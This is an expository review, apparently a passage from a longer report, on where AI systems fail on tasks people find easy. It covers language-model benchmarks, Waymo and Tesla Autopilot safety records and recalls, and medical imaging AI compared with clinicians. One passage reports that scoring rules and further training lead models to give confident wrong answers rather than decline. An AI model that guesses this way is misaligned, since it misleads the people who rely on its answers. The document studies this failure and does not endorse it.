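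Wu and colleagues tested draft questions on a strong model, kept those it failed, and used software to hide the trap better in those it passed, so these figures are not estimates of everyday failure rates. A more useful result for deployers is that the models often had the relevant knowledge. When asked about the same fact without the surrounding task, most of the models that had noticed the trap but complied could state what was wrong.

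As with ARC-AGI-3, a score on a language task applies only to the setup that produced it, including the instructions around the question. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car wash question correctly in all 100 trials when given a short set of instructions on how to reason. With the same instructions inside the longer prompts of a working product, it answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one prompt and 6 of 20 with another.

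Scores on such questions have risen quickly. SimpleBench is a multiple-choice test of more than 200 questions about space, time, social situations and verbal tricks. On it, o1-preview scored 41.7%, and by November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro had reached 76.4%. People averaged 83.7%, though only nine took the test. A year later SimpleBench had struck out its statement that people outperform every model, and Tabbit, a website that summarises AI products, gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 86.6%. People miss about one question in six, so not all of the test's questions are easy for them.

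Humanity's First Exam (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) reports the most recent results. The five best models got 96 to 98% right on a single try and 100% when one success in four tries was enough. When they had to succeed on every try and on all four variants of a question, their average fell to 85.8%, and one of the other models scored only 18.6%. Vision accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less on vision than on text.

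All these tests used questions that somebody had written or selected to trip models up. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, used ordinary examinations instead. They gave 21 models, some as weak as Llama 2, questions from the US medical licensing examination, the SAT and Cambridge English reading tests, for which they had results from real students. Among the third of questions that students found easiest, the share that more than half of the models missed was zero in two of the four question sets, 0.4% in another and 1.3% in SAT mathematics. An individual model could still have other weak points, because these figures leave out questions that half of the models or fewer missed.

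The best models have therefore largely stopped making several of the errors seen from 2020 to 2023. They seldom miss plainly worded, school-style questions, and changing the numbers in a simple puzzle no longer makes the better reasoning models much less accurate. The best models still make mistakes when they read pictures or when a question's wording suggests a wrong answer, and they don't give the right answer every time. Smaller models still have more of these failures.

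A safe operating region for routine text questions now looks plausible, but these tests are too small to establish one. Even a perfect score on 544 independent prompts, the number in Humanity's First Exam, would rule out only failure rates above about 0.6% (3/544). None of the newer tests measured how often people accept a wrong answer as correct, so they don't change the 2024 result on whether people catch errors.

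### Why easy questions go wrong

One proposed cause is how a model receives text. Software first cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with a number. A common word may be a single token, so the model gets no direct information about its letters and must have learned its spelling from other text. This makes anagrams difficult. Sums have a similar problem. The software for GPT-4 cut long numbers into groups of up to three digits starting from the left, so 3913 became 391 and 3. Addition requires lining numbers up from the right, so groups cut from the left may not line up.

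Aaditya Singh and DJ Strouse tested this explanation in *Tokenization counts* (2024). They put commas in the numbers so that the digits were grouped from the right, and GPT models added more accurately. This is direct evidence that tokens contribute to errors in arithmetic.

Tokens do not explain models' errors on the puzzle about Alice. Nezhurina and colleagues kept its opening sentence, with similar numbers, but asked different questions, such as how many siblings Alice has. Models that had failed the original answered these control questions well, and most of the swings in accuracy disappeared, so the models could evidently read the numbers, handle the family relations and add. The car wash question involves no spelling or arithmetic.

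A second explanation is that training a language model to predict the next token in a vast amount of text makes it favour continuations that are common there. Errors are then more likely when the right answer is an unusual piece of text, or when the question resembles a common one with a different answer. People may not notice any change in difficulty, because the steps needed are the same.

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Tom McCoy and colleagues tested whether a model's accuracy depends on how probable the answer is. They asked GPT-4 to decode a simple cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It succeeded 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sequence of words but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. This is good experimental evidence because the probability of the text changed while the decoding procedure stayed the same. In a follow-up,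 they found that o1-preview did much better on rare kinds of task but was still sensitive to how probable the answer was.

Tang explains the car wash error similarly, saying that walking makes sense for most nearby destinations and the model follows that pattern. Wu and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation, because accuracy was lower on requests with more distracting numbers and models often showed the missing knowledge once the task was removed. But neither study measured how common the different wordings are in training text, so for everyday questions the explanation is still inferred from the pattern of errors.

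Zhou and colleagues suggested a third cause without testing it. To raise benchmark scores, developers may add more difficult examples to the training data or give more weight to sophisticated sources, so easy material has less influence on what the model learns. This would cause errors on easy questions only if skill gained on hard examples doesn't carry over to easy ones.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found that training on questions of one difficulty often fails to carry over to questions of another. They divided test questions into ten groups by difficulty and trained seven models on one group at a time. The gains were largest for neighbouring groups and shrank with distance, and models sometimes did worse on distant groups than they had before the training. However, the models were small, the added training was brief, and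 the groups reflected difficulty for models rather than for people. Some earlier studies had also found that training on hard examples does help with easy ones. The experiment makes it more credible that the mix of training questions can lead models to fail on easy ones, but it does not show that this caused any particular failure in a leading model.

The last proposed cause is a penalty for declining to answer. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal, a guess with any chance of success beats a refusal. If a wrong answer loses three points, a guess that is right with probability *p* scores *p* − 3(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 0.75. Developers who train or select models with the first scoring rule will tend to get models that always answer. Human raters who mark down hedged replies have the same effect.

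There is strong evidence that further training reduces refusals. Zhou and colleagues compared raw and further-trained versions of the same LLaMA and BLOOM models, which shared their original training data. The further-trained versions avoided far fewer questions and gave far more wrong answers. It is less clear whether penalties for declining to answer caused this. BLOOM's further training used a range of tasks with set answers and no human ratings, yet those models changed in the same direction. Training a model to always produce an answer may be enough to reduce refusals. A penalty for declining can explain why a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, but not why it lacks the right answer to an easy question.

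### Difficulty scores from models

Two further findings concern how to measure or estimate difficulty rather than where current models fail. In the first, Kordi and colleagues worked out the difficulty of questions from AI models' answers. They collected results for six well-known tests from a public leaderboard, with more than 4,000 models for each test, and applied the same kind of statistical model that Tan and colleagues used for children's answers.

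These model difficulty scores correlated only weakly with most of the labels people use for difficulty, such as school grade, experts' ratings or question length. The strongest correlation was 0.56, with answer length in one set of mathematics problems, but on a broad test of academic knowledge the correlation with answer length was −0.28. The correlation with the number of reasoning steps was 0.49 in one mathematics test and −0.08 in another.

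But such labels are poor measures of how hard people find a question. People do not necessarily fail questions from higher school grades more often, and the labels do not consistently agree with one another. Li and colleagues made a better comparison, using real students' results. The correlation between model and student difficulty was 0.13 for the medical examination and 0.30 to 0.39 for the other three sets. The medical figure is low partly because at least nine models in ten got about three quarters of the questions right, which leaves few errors for ranking the questions by difficulty.

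Li and colleagues showed models questions with their correct answers and asked how hard students would find each one. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.28 with the students' results. GPT-4.1 had the highest correlation, at 0.44, and the newer GPT-5 had 0.34, so better problem-solving did not bring better estimates. The models' ratings bunched together and leaned towards "easy". Organisations cannot yet rely on models' estimates of which tasks people find hard.

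Li and colleagues also checked whether models gave higher difficulty ratings to the questions they got wrong. Given one question a model missed and one it answered correctly, the model rated the missed one as harder 56% of the time on average, where chance would give 50%. A model's rating of difficulty for humans was therefore a poor predictor of its own errors. Li and colleagues call this a lack of introspection, but the models were rating difficulty for students, and a model could correctly rate a question as easy for students and still get it wrong. Asking a model directly how likely it is to be wrong might predict its errors better, but this result doesn't test that.

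## Driving: which situations are hard for people and which for automated vehicles

Driving allows a more direct comparison than language tests, because people and automated vehicles do the same job on the same streets and crashes are recorded for both. However, crash records do not cover every failure, such as an automated vehicle stopping in the middle of a junction.

The results depend on the type of system. Driver assistance (Level 2 automation), such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls the speed while a person watches the road. A Level 4 system drives by itself within set limits, and nobody needs to sit at the wheel. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs such a service in 15 US cities. When a car using driver assistance crashes, the person has often failed as well as the system, so the crash is weaker evidence about the system alone.

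### Matched crashes

In *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) looked for situations that are more common in crashes of automated vehicles than in crashes of human-driven ones. Their main analysis covers 548 crashes of Level 4 vehicles in California. They matched each one with five crashes of human-driven vehicles at the same place, or at a similar place within five miles, and controlled for the type of road, the day of the week and the time of day. The matching is meant to remove differences in traffic and road design.

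They report the results as odds ratios. If a fifth of a group's crashes happen in rain, the odds of rain in that group are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The odds ratio is the automated vehicles' odds divided by the ordinary cars' odds. A value of 1 means rain is equally common in both groups' crashes, and a value below 1 means it is less common in the automated vehicles' crashes.

| Feature of the crash | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
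|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ran off the road | 0.02 | 0.01–0.05 |
| One vehicle hit the side of another | 0.17 | 0.09–0.33 |
| Vehicle was entering a traffic lane | 0.27 | 0.21–0.34 |
| Vehicle was going straight ahead | 0.30 | 0.18–0.50 |
| Rain | 0.34 | 0.20–0.58 |
| Rear-end collision | 0.46 | 0.32–0.66 |
| Vehicle was reversing | 0.49 | 0.37–0.66 |
| Vehicle was turning | 1.99 | 1.42–2.78 |
| Dawn or dusk | 5.25 | 2.55–10.79 |

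Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that radar helps automated vehicles in rain, and that fast reactions keep them from running off the road. They think shadows, reflections and changing light may interfere with the sensors at dawn and dusk. Turning requires the vehicle to choose a lane, plan a path and predict what oncoming drivers and pedestrians will do. They did not test any of these explanations.

The main weakness is that the study includes only vehicles that crashed, so the odds ratios compare the mix of crashes in the two groups, not the number of crashes per mile. An automated vehicle that rarely crashes in daylight could have a high share of its crashes at dusk and still be safer at dusk than a human driver. The ratios also don't establish the study's conclusion that automated vehicles are generally safer in most scenarios. Abdel-Aty and Ding call a direct comparison of the two groups' crashes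 unworkable because one group drives so much more than the other.

The dusk result is also fragile. Before matching, the pattern was the opposite: dawn and dusk accounted for 3.5% of automated vehicles' crashes and 4.9% of ordinary cars'. If the share was still about 3.5% among the 548 matched crashes, only about 19 of them happened at dawn or dusk. Matching by time of day also removes most of the differences in light, so the estimate depends on the few sets of crashes where a difference remained.

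Two further problems affect all the results. First, a person was driving in many of the "automated" crashes. For example, when a Level 4 vehicle ran into the back of an ordinary car, it was in manual mode 72% of the time, and the study doesn't describe removing such crashes from the matched set. Second, operators of automated vehicles must report even very minor contact, while the data on ordinary crashes came from police records. This difference could partly explain why the study found fatal injuries to be much rarer in the automated vehicles' crashes.

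Driver assistance (Level 2) needs to be treated separately from Level 4 automation because it accounts for automated vehicles' apparent weakness in rain in the unmatched figures. Rain was present in 11% of all the automated vehicles' crashes, against 5% for ordinary cars. The 11% combines Level 2 and Level 4 vehicles, and the Level 2 share was almost 14 percentage points higher than the Level 4 share. The Level 4 share was therefore about 4.5%, slightly below that of ordinary cars.

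### Waymo's crash rates

Crashes per mile are a better measure of risk. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It publishes its crash counts beside an estimate of how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The following figures are for crashes in which anyone was hurt, regardless of who was at fault.

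| Crash type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Two vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary (follows from an earlier collision) | 55 | 23 | −59% |
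| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| All others | 20 | 3 | −85% |

Overall, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes than the human estimate and 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone.

These counts also show that an odds ratio can mislead. Front-to-rear crashes are 88 of Waymo's 167 crashes in the table, but 169 of the 989 expected from human drivers. The odds ratio is (88/79)/(169/820) ≈ 5.4, about the same as the dusk result in the matched study. Yet Waymo has roughly half as many front-to-rear crashes as human drivers would. They make up a large share of its total because it has avoided a larger proportion of the other types.

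Waymo's smaller improvement on front-to-rear crashes is probably due to other people's driving. Abdel-Aty and Ding collected data on 319 rear-end crashes between Level 4 and ordinary vehicles, and in 252 of them the ordinary vehicle hit the automated one. An automated vehicle can't do much about a driver who fails to brake behind it, but it may still contribute to the crash, since a car that hesitates longer than drivers expect is easier to run into.

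Waymo's figures don't suggest that turning is especially dangerous for its cars, because turning crashes happen mostly at intersections, where Waymo has 96% fewer injury crashes. The matched study used data up to 2023 from several companies, so both results could be right about the vehicles they cover. Waymo doesn't break its figures down by time of day, so the question about dusk remains open.

When the eight named crash types are ranked by number of crashes, the rank correlation between people and Waymo is about 0.19, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few types. Single-vehicle crashes, such as hitting a lamp post, are the fourth most common type for people and the rarest for Waymo. Secondary crashes are seventh for people and second for Waymo. Waymo still has fewer injury crashes of every type than people do. Someone who expected its cars to struggle most at intersections, where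 people crash most, would have been wrong, but would have erred on the side of caution.

Waymo has an interest in these figures, but it takes the crash counts from reports it must file with the national regulator, and other researchers can download the data. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues describe the method in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). The estimate for human drivers adjusts for the roughly 32% of injury crashes missing from police records, though that is a national figure and may not fit each city.

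The comparison is with an average across all drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. An attentive, sober driver would be harder to beat. The figures also leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles for a comparison, and the cities covered get little or no snow.

### Autopilot and stopped vehicles

A system can perform well on average and still fail in situations that an attentive driver handles easily. The best-documented examples involve driver assistance. In August 2021 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating Tesla's Autopilot because cars using it had repeatedly hit emergency vehicles parked at the scene of earlier accidents.

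NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) describes sixteen crashes into emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. All of them happened on controlled-access highways, which have no junctions or cross traffic and are among the simplest roads to drive on. Where there was video, the scene had been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact, enough time for a car at 70 mph to cover about 250 metres. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than a second before the collision.

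The investigation later widened to 956 crashes in which Autopilot had reportedly been in use. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path in 211 of them, and these crashes killed 14 people. For 109 of the 211, investigators could measure how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
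|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

More than half of these hazards were in view for at least five seconds. Few of the crashes, then, involved the sudden events that are hard for everyone. Some of Autopilot's other crashes happened in situations that people also find hard. In 145 of the 956 crashes, the car lost its grip in slippery conditions, such as a wet road.

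A common explanation for the crashes into stopped vehicles is that automotive radar had trouble distinguishing them from harmless stationary objects. Radar measures how far away an object is and how fast the gap is closing. A car travelling at 30 metres per second closes on a car doing 25 at only 5 metres per second, so the system can identify the car ahead as moving traffic. It closes on a parked fire engine at 30, but also on bridges, road signs and metal plates in the road. Older radars were poor at measuring an object's height and exact direction, and could not reliably tell a fire engine in the lane from a sign above it. A car that braked for every stationary echo would constantly be stopping for no reason. Engineers therefore designed many systems to ignore or discount these echoes and rely on the camera to recognise the fire engine.

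The radar explanation makes engineering sense, but NHTSA did not attribute the crashes to it, and it cannot explain all of them. In 2021 Tesla began selling its Model Y in North America without radar. NHTSA describes a fatal crash in July 2023 in which a 2023 Model Y hit a lorry turning across a Virginia highway, and another in which a 2022 Model Y hit a child getting off a school bus in North Carolina. An attentive driver could have seen both hazards.

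A camera-based system has a different problem with such scenes. It learns to recognise objects from examples, and ordinary driving footage rarely shows a fire engine parked at an angle across a fast lane, perhaps at night with its lights flashing. A person who has never seen one there still recognises a large object in the way. This explanation is also plausible, but the investigation did not test it.

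Drivers' inattention also contributed to these crashes, so the investigation does not measure how often Autopilot alone would miss a stopped vehicle. NHTSA also could not determine how often cars crashed with Autopilot on, because Tesla's automatic reporting missed many crashes. The investigation does show that Autopilot repeatedly failed at something easy for an attentive person.

Tesla recalled all cars with Autopilot in December 2023 because the system did too little to keep drivers attentive. NHTSA closed its investigation of Autopilot the following April after finding a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. It then opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The finding was about how the system supervised drivers, so it is not evidence that later versions were any better at detecting stopped vehicles.

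### School buses

When an American school bus stops to load or unload children, other traffic must generally wait until the driver turns off the flashing red lights and folds back the stop arm. In September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it. The car crossed in front of the bus, close to children getting off, and continued down the other side (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

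Waymo explained the fault when it recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles that December. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars were designed to get out of the way of priority vehicles such as buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved off to clear the way.

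The cars had therefore detected the buses and stopped for them. They failed because the software wrongly predicted that the buses were about to leave, and then gave the wrong rule priority. A person knows that a bus letting children off is not about to leave. The fault was also new. The previous version had the feature for making way but did not behave like this, so an organisation that had tested that version around school buses might have found nothing wrong.

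Waymo updated all the cars between 5 and 17 November 2025, but the violations continued. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, looked into one in Austin on 12 January 2026. According to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past.

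In this case, a person made the decisive mistake. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them while the Waymo car was waiting. Stopping for a school bus has low perceived difficulty because the rule is simple and the signals are bright. Its human difficulty, measured by how often drivers fail to stop, may be much higher.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall was adequate. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo had declared the fix complete, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. Schools had recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo replied that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026, St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. That suggests improvement, although a car can pass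 a bus illegally without being cited.

### Dark signals, floods and police

In December 2025 a power cut switched off traffic signals across a large part of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and held up traffic. Drivers should treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and take turns, and Waymo's software had the same rule. The cars crossed thousands of other dark signals that day. The company said its cars sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to cross, and the power cut produced more requests than the staff could answer promptly.

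The system could therefore usually handle a single dark traffic signal, but a large number of them at once overloaded the people who helped the cars in uncertain situations. Human drivers don't depend on a shared group of people for help. They can settle who goes first by eye contact, a wave or edging forward.

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and drove in. The Washington Times (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio and that the flood swept the car away. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. As a temporary measure, it stopped running them when and where faster roads were more likely to flood.

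The recall report gives no technical cause. Deep floods are rare, so few would appear in recorded driving, and developers can simulate only the kinds they think of. Slowing down is also the right response to a shallow puddle, which is far more common and can look much the same from above. A person can use other clues, such as a kerb that has disappeared or drivers ahead turning round. But people also drive into floodwater, and the US National Weather Service has long run a campaign, "Turn Around Don't Drown", to stop them.

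Flooding was still a problem in November 2026, when several Waymo robotaxis got stuck on San Francisco streets during a storm and caused traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service there, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) describes a second pause the following week, before a storm arrived. Keeping the cars off the road in bad weather reduces the danger but does not make them better at judging water.

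California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways that same month because of two incidents, which Paoletto (2026) describes in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Three cars entered a stretch of Highway 101 that was closed for construction, and another tried to pass police officers carrying out a traffic break. In a traffic break, police cars slow down in front of traffic, often weaving across the lanes, to hold it back. Drivers have to work out from the police cars' movements what the officers want. A system that treats the police car as an ordinary slow vehicle may try to pass it.

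Roadworks require improvisation because cones and temporary signs can contradict both the painted lanes and the car's stored map. The department said such incursions had happened again despite Waymo's corrective measures. Neither incident involved a collision or an injury. Waymo restricted its freeway driving in other states while it reviewed its performance.

### Odd errors and overall safety

Such stories are weak evidence of how often the failures happen, because a robotaxi that drives into a flood is more likely to make the news than a person who does the same. The number of incidents can also grow with the fleet even if the cars are improving. NHTSA lists 12 citations linked to the original school-bus fault, all within about seven weeks in the autumn of 2025. The agency estimated that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week at that time, which works out to roughly one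 citation per 1.2 million miles. This rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many stopped school buses the cars met and how often human drivers pass them.

Some well-publicised crashes also involve situations that are hard for anybody. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child, causing minor injuries. According to NHTSA (2026), the child had run across the street from behind a double-parked car. The crash is therefore poor evidence that automated vehicles fail where people find driving easy.

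The objection is also right that a system can make strange errors and still be safer overall. Any injury crash caused by a Waymo car's strange error on a city street would already be in the company's count, which is still 82% below the estimate for human drivers. For a passenger choosing between an average driver and a Waymo car on those streets, the total risk matters more than whether a person would have made the same mistakes.

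However, crash rates don't include every failure. The school-bus violations linked to the recall each put children at risk, but they caused no collisions, so they aren't in the crash figures. Nor are cases where a car blocks a junction without hitting anything. The comparison also excludes freeway crashes.

Cars in an automated fleet are also more likely than separate human drivers to make the same errors. All 3,067 recalled Waymo cars carried the same faulty software, whereas one driver who misunderstands the school-bus rule endangers only the buses on one route. But the shared software also let the company update every car within two weeks, faster than anyone could correct 3,067 human drivers.

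Waymo's crash record is also too short to show a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes alone, as the company itself says. By the 3/*p* rule, even 271.3 million miles without a fatal crash would rule out only fatal-crash rates above about one per 90 million miles. Abdel-Aty and Ding cite a rate of one death per 108 million miles for human drivers in California, so a perfect record would not yet have shown that the cars were safer in this respect. A rare failure that kills people could therefore still be missing from an otherwise excellent record.

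## Medicine: which cases are hard for clinicians and which for AI

In medicine, researchers can give the same X-ray to a radiologist and an AI system, check both answers against a biopsy or a panel of experts, and see whether they make errors on the same patients. The comparison is less direct in driving. Crash records show which kinds of situation are dangerous for people and for automated vehicles, but the two never meet exactly the same traffic.

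Medical studies usually report sensitivity, the share of patients with a disease whom a clinician or AI system correctly flags, and specificity, the share of patients without it whom they correctly clear. These overall scores don't show whether clinicians and AI systems make errors on the same patients. Suppose a radiologist and an AI system each have a sensitivity of 90%. Among 100 patients with cancer, they might miss the same ten people or ten entirely different people each. Clinicians' sense of difficulty would be a good guide to the AI's errors in the first case but a poor one in the second.

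### Neck fractures and mouth lesions

Some of the best evidence that clinicians and AI struggle with the same cases comes from a study of neck fractures. Sung, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter, Multinational, and Multivendor Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Application*, ran a commercial system on CT scans of 328 patients, 155 of whom had a fresh fracture. Two radiologists read every scan without seeing the AI's output, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two disagreed about 25 scans, which can reasonably be called the hard cases. The AI was wrong on 10 of those 25 (40%) and on 19 of the other 303 (6%).

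The fractures it missed also seem like ones people would find hard to spot. In nine of the 15, the broken bone had not shifted, and in the other six it had shifted by at most about 3 mm. The most common cause of false alarms was wear and tear in older spines.

Both radiologists had read the scan the same way in 19 of the AI's 29 errors. Rechecking the AI only on disputed scans would be efficient, since a hospital would find about a third of the errors by looking at 8% of the scans, but it would miss the rest. To identify the disputed scans, the hospital would also need two radiologists to read every scan, which would leave little reason to use the AI. The study dropped eight scans because the radiologists could not settle on an answer, so its results don't cover the cases that were probably hardest for people. Employees of the company that sells the system co-wrote the study.

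Hassanein, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-dependent performance of multimodal AI model in oral diagnosis*, used perceived difficulty instead. Two senior clinicians sorted 300 mouth lesions into easy, medium and hard before anyone saw the results. Easy lesions were common and typical, while hard ones were rare or looked like something else. Two specialists and Google's Gemini Pro 2.5 then gave the most likely diagnosis for each lesion from a photograph and a short history, and the researchers checked these against biopsy results. They prompted the model in three ways: asking directly, telling it to reason step by step, and telling it to criticise its own first answer.

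| Difficulty | Specialists correct | AI, asked directly | AI, step by step | AI, self-criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (84 lesions) | 89% | 43% | 68% | 57% |
| Medium (108) | 75% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Hard (108) | 25% | 33% | 33% | 25% |

Both the AI and the specialists did worst on the hard lesions. But almost all of the specialists' advantage came from the easy lesions, where the AI got about a third wrong even with the best prompt. When asked directly, the AI did worse on easy lesions than on medium ones. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models, which are less accurate on hard questions but also get easy ones wrong.

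However, the published statistics do not fit a sample of 300 lesions. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by six percentage points over the direct question, which would be a net gain of 18 lesions in 300. But the paper counts only four lesions that step-by-step reasoning alone got right and two that the direct question alone got right. That is a net gain of two, which is 6% of about 33. Every count in the medium and hard groups is also a multiple of nine, as would happen if a smaller sample had been scaled up. If the tests used about 33 lesions, only about nine were easy, so the result on easy lesions is weak evidence.

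### Brittle bones and mammograms

Children with osteogenesis imperfecta, or brittle-bone disease, break bones so often that old and healing fractures change how their skeletons look. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues (2025) gave 336 X-rays from 48 such children to seven radiologists and a commercial fracture detector. At least five of the seven radiologists contradicted the AI on 86 findings, and they were right about 76 of them.

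In 52 of those 76, the AI missed a fracture. It missed 80 fractures in all, so about two thirds of its misses were fractures that most of the radiologists found. There were only three cases in which the AI found a fracture that most of the radiologists had missed.

The figure of 76 out of 86 exaggerates the gap between the AI and a single radiologist, because an opinion shared by five specialists is more reliable than one person's. Across whole examinations, the average radiologist was right 83.4% of the time and the AI 74.8%. Two other paediatric radiologists set the correct answers, so the standard came from the same profession, although they could also see each child's history and earlier X-rays. The radiologists became more accurate when they could see the AI's output, so a tool that misses what specialists find easy can still help them.

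There is less evidence from mammograms. In *Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, Lewis, Wells and colleagues (2026) gave 30 cases to 35 readers and to an AI system that scores each case for the probability of cancer. Senior radiologists had chosen cases that showed specks of calcium, which may be harmless or an early sign of cancer. Ten of the cases were cancers. More than half of the readers were wrong on six of the 30 cases, and the AI was wrong on seven, but only one case was in both groups.

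This is limited evidence that human and machine difficulty differ, because two unrelated sets of errors of these sizes would share only 6 × 7/30 = 1.4 cases on average. The result shows no sign of agreement, but 30 cases are too few to rule out a moderate amount. Lewis and colleagues also cite earlier work from their own group in which AI and human readers had similar patterns of difficulty.

Which cases count as AI errors also depends on the cut-off score above which the AI's answer counts as "cancer". The researchers chose 0.2 because it gave the best results on these same 30 cases. One cancer that 97.1% of readers caught scored 0.449. Lewis and colleagues call this score relatively modest, but it is well above the cut-off and slightly above the average for the cancers, 0.42. A clearer failure is a cancer that 62.9% of readers found but the AI scored at 0.087. The AI also detected three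 cancers that most readers missed. In two of them the calcium was faint, and Lewis and colleagues think less experienced readers overlooked it because they did not zoom in and search carefully.

### How a study can distort difficulty

How a study defines a hard case can itself produce agreement between people and AI. In *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, Joslyn, Faulkner and colleagues (2025) criticise a study by Ndiaye and colleagues that compared a commercial AI product with 11 veterinary radiologists on 50 sets of X-rays of dogs and cats. That study rated each finding's ambiguity by how much the readers' opinions varied, and it counted the AI as one of the readers.

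Suppose five radiologists all call a bone normal and the AI calls it abnormal. The case is easy for people, because the radiologists agree. But counting the AI's answer as a sixth reading introduces disagreement, so the AI's mistake makes the case look harder. Enough such mistakes would make the AI seem to fail mainly where people struggle. A deployer who wanted to know whether the AI fails on easy cases would miss some of those failures, because the cases would no longer look easy.

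Ndiaye and colleagues also took the median opinion as the correct answer, again including the AI's. When the radiologists were evenly split, the AI's own opinion could therefore determine whether its answer counted as correct. Joslyn and colleagues recommend an independent measure of difficulty, such as confirmed diagnoses that radiologists often miss. Disagreement between clinicians can also be used if the AI's opinion is excluded, as in the study of neck fractures.

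Selecting cases because the AI failed them produces the opposite distortion. Suppose a radiologist and an AI system each misread 100 of 1,000 scans and their errors are unrelated. If a researcher uses the 100 scans the AI misread as "difficult cases", the AI scores 0% on them and the radiologist about 90%. If the researcher uses the scans the radiologist misread, the scores are reversed. Neither set shows which of them reads scans better. Comparing the AI's errors with the remaining scans can still show whether the AI's failures are also harder for people. Here the radiologist misreads about 10% of both groups, so the scans the AI misread are no harder than average for a person.

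Kang, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Strengthening deep-learning models for intracranial hemorrhage detection*, built a set of this kind. Their system for finding bleeding in the brain had a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 86% on 986 scans. They then chose 161 difficult scans, 91 from a Korean hospital because the system had been wrong or unsure about them, and 70 from an Indian dataset because three human annotators had disagreed about them. The AI was right on 44% of these 161 scans, and six neurology specialists were right on 64 to 76%.

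Kang and colleagues wanted to understand difficult cases and did not present this as a contest. More than half of the scans were included because the AI had done badly on them, which biases any comparison against it. The specialists also met to discuss the official answers and changed 48 of the 161, nearly a third. The corrections raised the AI's score only to 49%, so faulty answers do not explain most of its errors.

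### Which chest X-ray findings get missed

Two X-ray readers can make the same number of mistakes but do very different amounts of harm. Plesner, Müller and colleagues studied chest X-rays from 1,961 patients, taken at four Danish hospitals in January 2020, in *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024). RSNA, the society that published the study, summarises the method in *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024). A commercial AI tool scored each X-ray for the chance that it showed anything remarkable. The hospitals' radiology reports had described 158 remarkable X-rays as unremarkable. The researchers set the AI's cut-off so that it also missed 158, and a chest radiologist graded every miss without knowing whether it came from the AI or a hospital report.

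The AI's misses were more serious than the radiologists'. HCPLive's *AI Tool Can Rule Out Unremarkable Pathology on Chest X-Ray* reports critical miss rates of 2.2% for the AI and 1.1% for the radiologists. A miss was critical if the finding was serious enough that the radiologist would, for instance, have phoned the referring doctor at once. The rates for important but non-critical misses were 4.1% and 3.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

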